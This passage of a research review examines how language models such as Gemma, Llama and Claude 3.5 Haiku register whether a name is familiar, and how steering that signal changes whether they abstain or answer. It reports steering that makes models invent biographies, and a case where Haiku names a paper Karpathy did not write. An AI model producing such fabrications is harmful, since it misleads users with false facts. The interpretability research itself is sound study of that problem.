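| Well-known | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.39) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.08) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.00) |
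| Obscure but real | 0.81 (0.67 to 0.90) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.08) | – |
| Invented | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.77) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.08) | – |

Before any edit, the model declined to describe 10 of the 42 well-known athletes. At a dose of −24 it described none of them. For the obscure and invented athletes combined, abstention fell from 0.73 (61 of 84) to zero at a dose of 8 and stayed there at higher doses. Between the extremes, abstention fell steadily as the dose rose, with a rank correlation of −0.99 for the well-known athletes, so an experimenter can also set it to intermediate levels.

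Before any steering, the model abstained more often on obscure real athletes than on invented ones. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a model that simply detected whether a person exists would be expected to abstain more often on the invented ones.

At doses of 8 or more, the model fluently invents biographies for athletes it had declined to describe. Brzezinka measures this as the share of replies about obscure and invented athletes that are coherent and not abstentions, which rose from 0.27 to 1.00. This share is almost equal to one minus the abstention rate, which was 0.73 before steering, because none of the steered replies was incoherent. It is a proxy for fabrication because nobody checked the facts in the replies. Any biography of an invented athlete is fabricated, but some details about obscure real athletes could be true, so 1.00 is an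 upper limit on the share of replies that are fabricated.

Always choosing the most likely token gives one reply per question, which might hide instability, so Brzezinka also sampled five replies per question, choosing tokens with some randomness. At a dose of −24, the model abstained in 97.6% of replies about the well-known athletes, and at a dose of 8 it abstained in about 2% of replies about the others.

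He relied on phrase matching, as Ferrando and colleagues did, which calls for caution given the gap that Che and Li found. Another language model checked 60 of his replies and agreed with the marker list on 95% of them. Even if every disagreement inflated the effect, that would not explain the change from 0.24 to 1.00. But 60 replies is a small sample, and the list would miss any new way of abstaining that appeared only under steering.

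### A coarse control

To test whether any push of the same size would have had the same effect, Brzezinka replaced the familiarity direction with random directions of equal length, testing three per layer. None produced an abstention in Polish at any dose. He also checked every reply for four signs of corruption (no text, repetition, a language other than Polish, or a jumble of unrelated tokens). Between 39% and 100% of the replies under random directions failed, and all of them failed at the doses where familiarity steering made the model abstain on every question. No reply steered along the familiarity direction failed the check.

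The control with random directions rules out the simplest rival explanation, that any large enough disturbance makes a model decline to answer. It shows little else, because a reply of jumbled tokens has no chance of containing one of the Polish phrases that mark an abstention. The random directions would have scored zero abstentions even if many meaningful directions could produce them. Brzezinka acknowledges that the test does not show that the familiarity direction is the only one with this effect.

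A sharper comparison would steer along other meaningful directions that leave the text readable, such as the difference between athletes and musicians or between long and short names. If steering along one of these also changed abstention, the effect would not be specific to familiarity. The familiarity direction contrasts famous people with a mixture of obscure and invented ones, so it may also encode how popular a person is, whether they exist, and what their name looks like.

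The four corruption checks are also easy to pass. They detect text that has collapsed, but a reply in fluent Polish can still lose the meaning of the question or change the athlete's sport, as happened with Leo Barnhorst in the earlier experiment.

### What the design leaves uncertain

Brzezinka built his direction from the same 126 athletes on whom he tested it, so it could have picked up accidental features of those names and looked more effective than it would on new ones. To check, he rebuilt the direction from a subset of the athletes and used it to separate well-known from unfamiliar athletes among the rest. Its AUROC was 0.800 on the held-out athletes and 0.802 on those used to build it, and it pointed almost exactly the same way as the full direction. This suggests that the direction is not overfitted to particular names. However, he ran the check on saved activations and did not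 steer any replies about held-out athletes, so the size of the steering effect on new names is unmeasured.

Editing every position raises a different problem. When Ferrando and colleagues edit only the prompt, the model writes each token of the reply without further interference. Brzezinka's edit continues to push while the model composes the answer, so it could work by changing how the model writes, for instance by making the opening words of a polite refusal more likely at each step, and not by changing whether the model takes the athlete to be familiar. An edit to the prompt alone, tested on held-out names, would help to separate the two. His finding is that the direction has a strong effect on abstention. He does not claim to have shown that the model's own sense of familiarity normally reaches the decision by this route. (A second direction, fitted at layer 44 to the difference between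 declined and answered questions, mostly lowers abstention and does nothing for well-known athletes.)

He steered only on athletes, who may be an unusually favourable case for steering. In his larger dataset, the unsteered model declined in 58% of its answers about real athletes and 64% about writers, but only 3% about cities. He interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies on top of the familiarity signal. If so, steering a city towards "unfamiliar" might have much less effect, because the model has almost no tendency to decline questions about cities that steering could trigger. The other three model families he examined never declined in 1,600 answers per model, and he did not test whether steering could make them decline.

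### The asymmetry in the 2024 result

In the 2024 experiment, making the models abstain was much easier than making them stop abstaining. Raising the known-entity latent lowered abstention only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. In Gemma-4-12B, however, Brzezinka eliminated abstention completely by making names look familiar, and this took a smaller dose than reaching total abstention on famous athletes.

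A low abstention rate before steering doesn't explain the weaker effect in 2024. Che and Li found that, without steering, Gemma 2 2B abstains on only about a third of questions about unknown entities, so it has less abstention to remove than Gemma-4-12B. But Llama 3.1 8B abstains often on such questions, and steering with its known-entity latent still had no effect.

The choice of direction is a likelier cause. Ferrando and colleagues raised each of two separate latents, whereas Brzezinka pushed a single direction both ways. A latent that detects known names well may not have much influence on abstention. The unknown-entity direction seems to have more, since removing it in Ferrando and colleagues' orthogonalised model cut abstention sharply. In Gemma 2 2B, reducing the "unknown" signal worked much better than adding to the "known" one. Brzezinka's direction does both at once because it is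 the difference between the two groups.

The studies also differ in the model, the layer, the tokens edited and the language of the questions, so this explanation remains a guess. One direct test would be to steer Gemma 2 2B with a negative dose of the unknown-entity latent, at the same prompt tokens as before, and score the replies with a judge.

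## How does the signal lead to an answer or an abstention?

Editing the signal at the name changes a reply that the model starts writing several tokens and many layers later. Researchers have proposed two accounts of what happens in between. In the attention account, which Ferrando and colleagues developed on Gemma models, the familiarity signal controls how much later layers read from the name. In the default-abstention account, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025 after studying the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model tends to abstain, and a familiar name switches that tendency off.

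### How a fact travels from the name to the answer

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP works on one token's vector at a time, while the heads move information between tokens. A head computes a key from each token's residual stream and a query from the residual stream of the token it is writing to. The better a key matches the query, the higher its token's score. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, then copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

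Suppose a prompt had only two tokens, a name with a score of 2 and another word with a score of 1. The name's weight would be e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. If an edit to the name's vector lowered its score to 0, the weight would fall to 0.27, and the head would copy much less from the name.

To find the heads that matter for recalling facts, Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt about a known entity, then on one about an unknown entity. They then repeated the unknown-entity run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the known-entity run. If this restores the known entity's answer, the activation carries information that the answer depends on. They measured the result in logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. In their example the known player's team is the Lakers, and the model's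 guess for the unknown player is the Warriors:

recovered = (Lakers logit − Warriors logit after the patch) / (Lakers logit − Warriors logit in the known-entity run)

In an invented example, if the Lakers lead by 6 in the known-entity run and by 4.5 after the patch, the patch has recovered 0.75 of the difference. A value of 1 means the patch fully restores the preference.

The results in Gemma 2 2B and 9B match a pattern earlier researchers found in other models. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads extract attributes from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Two of the later heads in Gemma 2 2B, L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3, are useful for players, films, songs and cities. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", both teams he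 has played for, and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the German town of Detmold, both heads promote "Westfalen".

Patching replaces everything the model has computed at one place, including the facts about the entity. It shows the route a fact takes, but not whether the familiarity latents affect that route.

### Changing how much the model reads from the name

The attention heads L18H5 and L20H3 attend more to the last token of a known name than to that of an unknown one. The familiarity latents are in layers 13 and 15, before these heads, so they could influence the keys that the heads compute. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues steered only the last token of the name and measured the attention it received. Raising the unknown-entity latent on known names lowered attention to that token, and raising the known-entity latent on unknown names increased it.

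They compared each familiarity latent with ten random latents at the same layer and dose, on 100 prompts, averaging over the heads in later layers. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the familiarity latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
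| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B. That model's second-best unknown-entity latent did better, with 9 of 10, but trying several latents makes finding one that works more likely.

These results make it likely that familiarity affects how the model retrieves facts. They are weaker evidence that reduced attention causes abstention. The Gemma attention tests used a dose of 100, whereas the abstention experiments used 400 to 550. At a dose of 100, Gemma 2 2B still named a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst. The two effects also did not always occur together in the larger models. In Gemma 2 9B, the best unknown-entity latent raised abstention but barely lowered attention. In Llama, the known-entity latent raised attention but did not reduce abstention.

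An attention head that reads less from a name delivers fewer facts to the end of the prompt, but a model without those facts can still guess, as base models do. Something else has to make "I don't know" more likely than a guess.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect what a model reports about its own knowledge. They used prompts such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." and subtracted the "No" logit from the "Yes" logit. Raising the unknown-entity latent on known entities reduced this difference, and raising the known-entity latent on unknown entities increased it. The effect was small, and the unedited model already favoured "Yes" for entities it did not know. Its familiarity signal therefore separates known from unknown entities much better than its explicit answers do.

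### A default that familiar names switch off

The Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs, a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. To build one, researchers train a more interpretable network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* calls the model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs a replacement model. The transcoder's units are called features and resemble SAE latents. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features are active and how much each one raises or lowers the activations of other features and the logit of the next token.

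Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked, in a chat format, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, and it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology.

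The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that are active on chat prompts in general, so the model leans towards abstaining before the content of the question has any effect. They also receive input from "unfamiliar name" features. Both the words of the name and a general feature for first names activate the "unfamiliar name" features, which suggests that the model treats names as unfamiliar by default.

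In a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball".

The known-entity features can also be active when the model lacks the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several features that were active for Jordan were also active here, though more weakly. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed abstention, and then produced a plausible title because it had no correct one. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

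The researchers then changed the features to see whether the replies would follow.

| Question | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise the known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress the known-answer features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise the unfamiliar-name features | Does not abstain |
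| A paper by Batson | Raise the known-answer features | Invents an answer, with a larger effect at higher doses |
| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress the known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually abstains |

Most of these results fit the account. The Karpathy edit is the most informative, because it makes the model abstain where, unedited, it fabricates an answer. The third row fits poorly, because unfamiliar-name features ought to help trigger abstention. The edits also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary values, which the researchers took to mean they had found only part of the mechanism. The study used only a few prompts, so it can't show how often a familiar name causes a fabrication.

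### What fine-tuning adds

Without the chat format, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" instead of abstaining. The weights are the same in both cases, so the chat format must trigger the abstention. This fits the link in the graph between chat-prompt features and "can't answer" features. The model probably learned that link in fine-tuning.

The Gemma experiments suggest that the familiarity signal existed before fine-tuning. Google trained the SAEs on the base model's activations, yet the unknown-entity direction found with them changed abstention in the chat model. If fine-tuning had created a wholly new detector of unfamiliar names, the old direction would probably have had little effect. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably repurposed an existing mechanism.

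The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a chat model starts from the base model's weights. Many directions will therefore have similar effects in both models, including ones that fine-tuning never made use of. The drop in abstention after orthogonalisation is harder to explain this way. A stronger test would check whether fine-tuning changed how the layers that read the direction respond to it.

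Fine-tuning can reuse an existing signal and still add something new. For harmful requests, the Anthropic researchers suggest that Haiku learned to recognise many specific kinds of harm during pretraining and that fine-tuning connected them to a new, more general "harmful request" feature. The "can't answer" features could have a similar origin. If so, the three model families in Brzezinka's study that have a familiarity signal but never abstain would lack the connection from that signal to abstention. He leaves open whether steering or further training could add it.

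### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts mostly describe different stages. In Gemma 2 2B, the model gathers the name into its last token in the early layers, the familiarity latents become active in the middle layers, and heads such as L18H5 then fetch the facts. The default-abstention account mainly concerns the competition near the end of the prompt between the pathways to an answer and to an abstention. A single familiarity signal could both help the heads retrieve a fact and suppress the tendency to abstain.

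The Gemma and Haiku results differ on which half of the signal has more influence. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the unknown-entity latent changed abstention far more than steering with the known-entity latent. In Haiku, raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, but raising the known-answer and known-entity features made it invent a sport for Batkin. These results aren't directly comparable, because the Gemma result is a rate over 100 questions and the Haiku results come from individual prompts.

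The choice of tokens may explain part of the difference. Ferrando and colleagues steered both the name and the tokens that end the user's instruction, so their edit could have acted directly on whatever in Gemma corresponds to the "can't answer" features. To find out how much of the effect depends on changes in attention, an experimenter could steer the name while holding every head's attention weights at their unedited values. If abstention still rose, changes in those weights would not be necessary for the effect.

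### What the graphs leave out

The attribution graphs in the Haiku study could not settle this because they take the attention weights as given. They show what information a head moved but not why it attended to one token more than another, which is what the familiarity latents change in Gemma. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, later called this a major gap in the method and added a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead breaks the match between queries and keys into a few interpretable components, with categories of meaning and the binding of related items as test cases.

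The graphs also explain active features better than inactive ones. This matters for fabrication, where the question is why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. Each graph covers one prompt, the transcoder only approximates the model's MLPs, and the published cases are ones where the method worked. The researchers also say it is unclear whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of its own knowledge or simply guesses, from the names involved, what it is likely to know. Che and Li found that doses within the natural range barely change abstention in Gemma 2 2B, which is a reason to doubt that either model relies on its familiarity signal at ordinary strength.

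### Newer models

Few circuit studies of entity names appear to cover models released since Claude 3.5 Haiku. Itai and colleagues (2026) still cite the Haiku study for the default-abstention mechanism. The closest newer work, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. It used questions that were unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name, such as a reading passage that does not contain the answer.

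They measured each model's leaning just before it wrote its first token:

Δ = (highest logit of any token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of any token that starts an abstention)

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and a negative Δ predicts that it will abstain. These predictions matched the model's reply in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was positive for more than a quarter of them.

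To find the parts responsible, they gave every attention head and MLP a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two separate runs, one with pressure to open every gate and one with pressure to close them. They classed a part as promoting answers if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. About 5% of a model's parts typically met one of these conditions. The parts promoting answers tended to be in earlier layers, and those promoting abstention in later ones.

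The gates sort parts of the model by how differently they behave on answerable and unanswerable questions. This doesn't show whether a part favours answering or abstaining, so the labels needed a separate test. Moderately scaling up each group's output had the effect expected from its label.

| | No edit | Answer-promoting parts scaled up | Abstention-promoting parts scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
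| Answers to unanswerable questions | 29.6% | 41.8% | 19.7% |
| Abstentions on answerable questions | 32.0% | 21.0% | 41.5% |

Removing the abstention-promoting parts made the models answer more often, as expected, with 17.1% of replies switching from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switching the other way. But removing the answer-promoting parts also made the models answer more often, with 31.7% of replies switching to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and that this separation collapses without them.

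In these models, the push towards answering builds up first and abstention comes later as a correction that is often too weak, whereas in Haiku abstention is the default and familiarity has to overcome it. The difference may come from the questions, since many unanswerable questions are about familiar things. If known-entity features suppress abstention in these models as they do in Haiku, they could do so even when no answer exists, much as in the Karpathy case. Nguyen and colleagues did not look for such features.

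Researchers outside the large companies could now repeat the Batkin and Jordan comparison on newer models with public weights. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open-source library for finding feature circuits and intervening on them. Its developers have tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

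## Does the model rely on this signal when nobody is steering it?

Strong steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention in Gemma 2 2B by 46 percentage points, which shows that editing the signal changes the model's replies. It doesn't show that the signal has the same role without steering, because the edit pushed the latent to values that no ordinary question produces.

Che and Li designed their study to address this gap. They kept each signal within its natural range and measured how much of the difference between answering and abstaining it could account for. The two published latents accounted for very little. Difference-of-means directions accounted for more, but how much depended on the model and the test.

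### What an oversized dose can set off

Suppose a later layer contains a unit that activates only when the unknown-entity latent's score exceeds 40 and then pushes the model towards an apology. This hypothetical unit would play no part in ordinary abstentions, because none of the unedited questions in the study took the score that high. But published steering raises the score far past 40, so the unit would fire strongly and the model would apologise. A researcher looking only at the reply would wrongly conclude that the latent also has this effect without steering.

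Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this kind of departure from natural activations pernicious because it activates a hidden pathway. Other departures are harmless. For example, if a later layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, and the edit v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output doesn't change. All three common kinds of intervention they tested, including edits along a difference of means, moved activations away from the natural distribution. Which pathway produces the abstentions matters to a researcher explaining why the model abstains on its own, but may not matter to an operator who only wants more abstentions.

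In real models, nobody knows in advance which interventions work for the right reason. So in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden units in four pretrained models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They set each unit's threshold just above the highest value any test prompt produced, so the models' answers to those prompts stayed the same. They then ran 1.4 million interventions and checked which successes disappeared when they switched the planted units off.

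Measuring how unusual an edited activation looks is a poor way to tell whether the edit works through the model's normal route. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two standard distance measures tended to place the misleading successes closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Using distance to pick out the misleading successes therefore did worse than chance in every model, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46.

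Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models, which have no planted units. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their usual range. They found the first candidate cases in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred an optimised search from the directions that carry the genuine signal, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such activity. Their check works best when individual units leave their usual range and is unreliable when only the combination of units is unusual, so the low figures do not rule out the problem.

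### The same latent at an ordinary value

To test whether the published effect requires an unusually large edit, Che and Li also tried one of ordinary size. They generated three replies to each of 400 new questions about unknown entities: one unedited, one with the unknown-entity latent set to 15.5, and one with it set to 117.8. The first value is near the 95th percentile of the latent's values on 88 development questions, and the second is the value that published steering reaches. They applied both edits only at the entity token.

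To move the latent from its current score p to a target z, they used

x_new = x + ((z − p) / g) d

where d is the latent's direction and g is the amount by which the score rises for each unit of d. An SAE uses one vector to read a latent and another to write it, so g need not be 1. For this latent it is about 0.285. A question with the median score of 4.8 needs about 38 units of d to reach the natural target and about 397 to reach the high one, which is close to the published dose of 400.

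| Condition | Median score at the entity token | Abstentions out of 400 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8 | 148 (37.0%) | – |
| Natural target | 15.5 | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| High target | 116.9 | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 |

The natural target turned 18 answers into abstentions and 12 abstentions into answers, a net gain of 6 abstentions. The upper end of the interval is a rise of about 4 points. The effect was this small even though the edit raised the latent's score by almost 11 on the median question, more than twice the average difference of 4.6 between known and unknown entities in a separate set of matched questions.

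All 400 questions were about unknown entities, and the latent was already active on many of them. If abstention depended only on whether the latent was active at all, raising it further would do little. The paired test described below addresses this weakness by also editing questions about known entities.

Even the high target raised abstention by only 12 points, compared with 46 for published steering, although the latent reached the same value at the entity token. The question sets differ but came from the same pool. The main difference between the methods is that published steering also edits every prompt token after the name, so most of its effect seems to depend on those later tokens.

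A test that finds almost nothing could be insensitive, so Che and Li applied the same kind of edit to the refusal direction they had fitted in the same model. Setting the activation's position along that direction to the average for refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 held-out prompts. An edit at one layer and one token can therefore have a large effect while staying within the natural range. The comparison is imperfect because the refusal edit targets a different behaviour and changes the last token of the prompt, much closer to the reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports that a refusal direction changes Gemma 2 2B's replies when the steering vector is no longer than the activation itself.

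### One entity under two names

The known-entity latent was tested differently, on the pairs of questions that use a common or a rare name for the same entity, such as the game names *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". If the latent causes the higher accuracy on common-name questions, copying its value from the common-name question into the rare-name question should recover the gain.

Che and Li ran this on 500 pairs. For comparison, they also copied the whole activation at the same layer and token.

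| Change to the rare-name question | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Use the common name instead | +11.2 (7.6 to 14.8) |
| Keep the rare name and copy the whole activation | +10.6 (7.2 to 14.0) |
| Keep the rare name and copy only the known-entity latent's value | −0.2 (−2.0 to 1.6) |

Copying the whole activation recovered almost all of the gain, so the information behind the gain was present at that layer and token. Copying only the latent's value recovered none of it. The edited value typically missed its target by 0.5% of the latent's standard deviation, so an inaccurate edit does not explain the failure.

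The result is strong evidence against the idea that the latent holds what the model knows about the entity. It is weaker evidence against the attention account, in which the latent changes how much later heads read from the name, because the activation for "BFP4F" may not contain the game's genre, in which case reading more from it would not help. Accuracy also doesn't measure abstention, so abstention needs a separate test.

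### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li separate four claims that researchers often conflate. A signal may track a concept, which the detection experiments show. It may control a behaviour, which steering shows. It may be sufficient, meaning its natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour. And the model may use it, meaning the behaviour depends on it in ordinary operation. Steering can't settle the last two claims. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a researcher who checks a representation only against the model's output can't establish what it represents.

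To test sufficiency and use, Che and Li paired each question about a known entity with a question of the same type about an unknown one. Let Y(c, z) be 1 if the model abstains on prompt c when the signal has value z, and 0 if it answers. Let K and U be the known and unknown prompts, with natural signal values z_K and z_U. The natural gap is the difference in abstention that the signal is supposed to explain:

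gap = mean of Y(U, z_U) − Y(K, z_K)

Installation puts the unknown entity's value into the known entity's prompt. It measures sufficiency:

installation = mean of [Y(K, z_U) − Y(K, z_K)] / gap

Removal puts the known entity's value into the unknown entity's prompt, and measures use:

removal = mean of [Y(U, z_U) − Y(U, z_K)] / gap

A score of 1 means the edit accounts for the whole gap, and a score of 0 means it accounts for none of it.

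Gemma 2 2B abstained on 86 of 148 unknown prompts and on 45 of the 148 known prompts paired with them, a gap of 41 abstentions, or 27.7 percentage points. When Che and Li replaced the unknown-entity latent's values in the known prompts with those from the unknown prompts, 13 answers became abstentions and 8 abstentions became answers. That is a net gain of 5 abstentions, or 0.122 of the gap. When they put the known values into the unknown prompts, 11 abstentions became answers and 8 answers became abstentions, a net loss of 3 abstentions, or 0.073 of the gap.

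Downstream rescue also measures use, by a different route. The experimenter makes an edit in an earlier layer that lowers abstention on unknown prompts, keeps that edit in place, and restores the signal to its natural value in a later layer. If abstention returns, the earlier edit was acting through the signal:

rescue = (abstention after restoring − abstention under the early edit) / (unedited abstention − abstention under the early edit)

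For a difference-of-means direction in Gemma 2 2B, an edit at layer 8 reduced abstentions on the unknown prompts from 86 to 64. Restoring the direction at layer 15 raised them only to 66, which recovers 2 of the 22 lost abstentions, a rescue score of 0.09.

Che and Li applied installation and removal to both latents and to difference-of-means directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran rescue only on the directions.

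| Signal | Pairs | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 148 | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | – |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 148 | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | – |
| Difference of means, Gemma 2 2B | 148 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Difference of means, Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
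| Verb-agreement latents, Pythia 70M | 232 | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

The last row is the positive case, which tests whether a small model continues "The nurse" with "is" and "The nurses" with "are". Earlier researchers had identified 147 latents in six places that govern this choice, and Che and Li tested them on new nouns. They measured the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural one, which averaged −3.21 after plural nouns and 4.10 after singular ones. Setting the latents to their singular-noun values after plural nouns raised the average to 3.71, 95% of the way to the singular average.

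The comparison shows that the tests can return high scores, but its conditions favour the positive case. That case uses 147 latents in six places instead of one latent in one place, tests a much simpler behaviour, and compares sentences that differ only in grammatical number. The known and unknown entities share only a question type, so they differ in many other ways that could contribute to the gap. The two difference-of-means directions are a fairer comparison for the latents because each is also a single direction edited at one token.

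The result for a set of latents also depends on how the experimenter writes the new values into the residual stream. Che and Li repeated the verb test with an edit that made the latents match their requested values far more closely. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE latents, so an edit that sets the latents more accurately can still be a worse imitation of what the model does.

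### Two models, opposite patterns

On the same 148 pairs, replacing the unknown entity's position along Gemma's difference-of-means direction with the known entity's reduced abstentions from 86 to 61. So a familiarity signal at the entity token does contribute to ordinary abstention in Gemma 2 2B, despite the latents' low scores, and most of that contribution lies outside the two published latents. One possible reason is that the SAE splits familiarity among many latents, and the search picked only the two that separated names best. Another is that the difference of means includes other properties that distinguish known from unknown entities, such as how foreign a name looks, and that some of these affect abstention.

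Either explanation is plausible, because the mismatch between steering vectors and SAE latents extends to many other concepts. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla checked whether the SAE latents for each of 950 concepts appeared among the 20 largest components of that concept's steering vector in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They did so at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than expected by chance.

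Llama's pattern is the reverse of Gemma's. Putting the unknown values into known prompts raised abstentions from 120 to 280 of 400, close to the 299 on unknown prompts. Removing them from the unknown prompts only lowered abstentions from 299 to 287. Making a familiar name look unfamiliar therefore often makes Llama abstain, but the opposite change does little to stop it abstaining. Ferrando and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they steered Llama.

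Redundancy is a simple explanation for such asymmetries. Suppose a model abstains if any one of three cues suggests that it lacks the answer. Adding one cue is then enough to make it abstain, but if all three are present, it still abstains after one is removed. If the model instead needs all three cues to abstain, removing one stops the abstention and adding one alone does nothing. Llama resembles the first case, and Gemma leans towards the second.

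Llama's rescue score doesn't fit this account well. The early edit at layer 12 reduced abstentions on unknown prompts from 299 to 249. If the direction's natural value at layer 15 were nearly sufficient for abstention, restoring it should have brought back most of the 50 lost abstentions, but it brought back 13. The 50 questions that changed may be unusual, or the installed value may work only in combination with other features of a known entity's prompt. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

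### Could the tests miss a signal that the model uses?

Later layers can partly cancel an edit, which would make a signal look less important than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how this happens in four chat models, including Gemma 2 9B, as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these core neurons' signal on a scale λ, where 1 is its natural value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict, and fitted

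contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of those 68. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core neurons even in the unedited model. Suppose the core adds 5 to the model's preference for the right verdict, and a counterweight subtracts 2 in proportion to the core's signal. Setting the core's signal to zero also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the preference falls by only 3, and a researcher would underestimate the core's contribution by 2.

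If familiarity has counterweights, Llama's removal score of 0.07 understates what its direction contributes, and the same may be true of the Gemma latents. Che and Li raise compensation as a possible explanation for Llama's weak removal effect and for the weak rescues in both models. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false verdicts, so finding out whether compensation applies here would take a similar experiment on abstention. Counterweights also don't change the practical finding, because an operator who wants to know whether the reply would differ without the signal needs the net effect, which removal measures.

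Editing only the entity token may also miss part of the signal. By layer 15, attention heads in earlier layers may already have copied some sign of unfamiliarity from the name to later tokens, which the edit can't change. This possibility is worth taking seriously because ablating the refusal direction at every layer and token lowered refusals far more than removing it at one.

The alias test weakens this objection for factual recall, because copying the whole activation at one token recovered 10.6 of the 11.2 points. The equivalent test for abstention would copy the whole activation at that token between the known and unknown prompts, which would show how much of the 41-pair gap passes through it. If half the gap did, a latent that accounted for 0.12 of the gap would account for about a quarter of the part that passes through the token. Copying natural values at every token from the name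 to the end of the prompt would test the wider version of the claim.

The Gemma sample is also small, at 148 pairs, because Che and Li excluded every entity they had used in their other analyses. The interval for the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34 on a gap of 41 pairs, so its true effect could be anywhere from 4 fewer abstentions to 14 more, which is about a third of the gap. The known-entity latent's removal score could be as high as 0.39. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many pairs.

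Even so, 148 pairs were enough to find a clear effect for the difference-of-means direction, whose removal interval starts at 0.46, above the upper end of both latents' intervals. The dose experiment, with 400 questions, also found almost no effect at natural values. These results make it unlikely that either latent is the main way an unfamiliar name leads to an abstention in Gemma 2 2B, though both could still play a minor role.

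### Activations that no prompt produces

Setting a latent to a natural value doesn't make the whole activation natural. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, almost surely, no prompt would produce the steered activation. Intuitively, a model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points will almost never land exactly on another.

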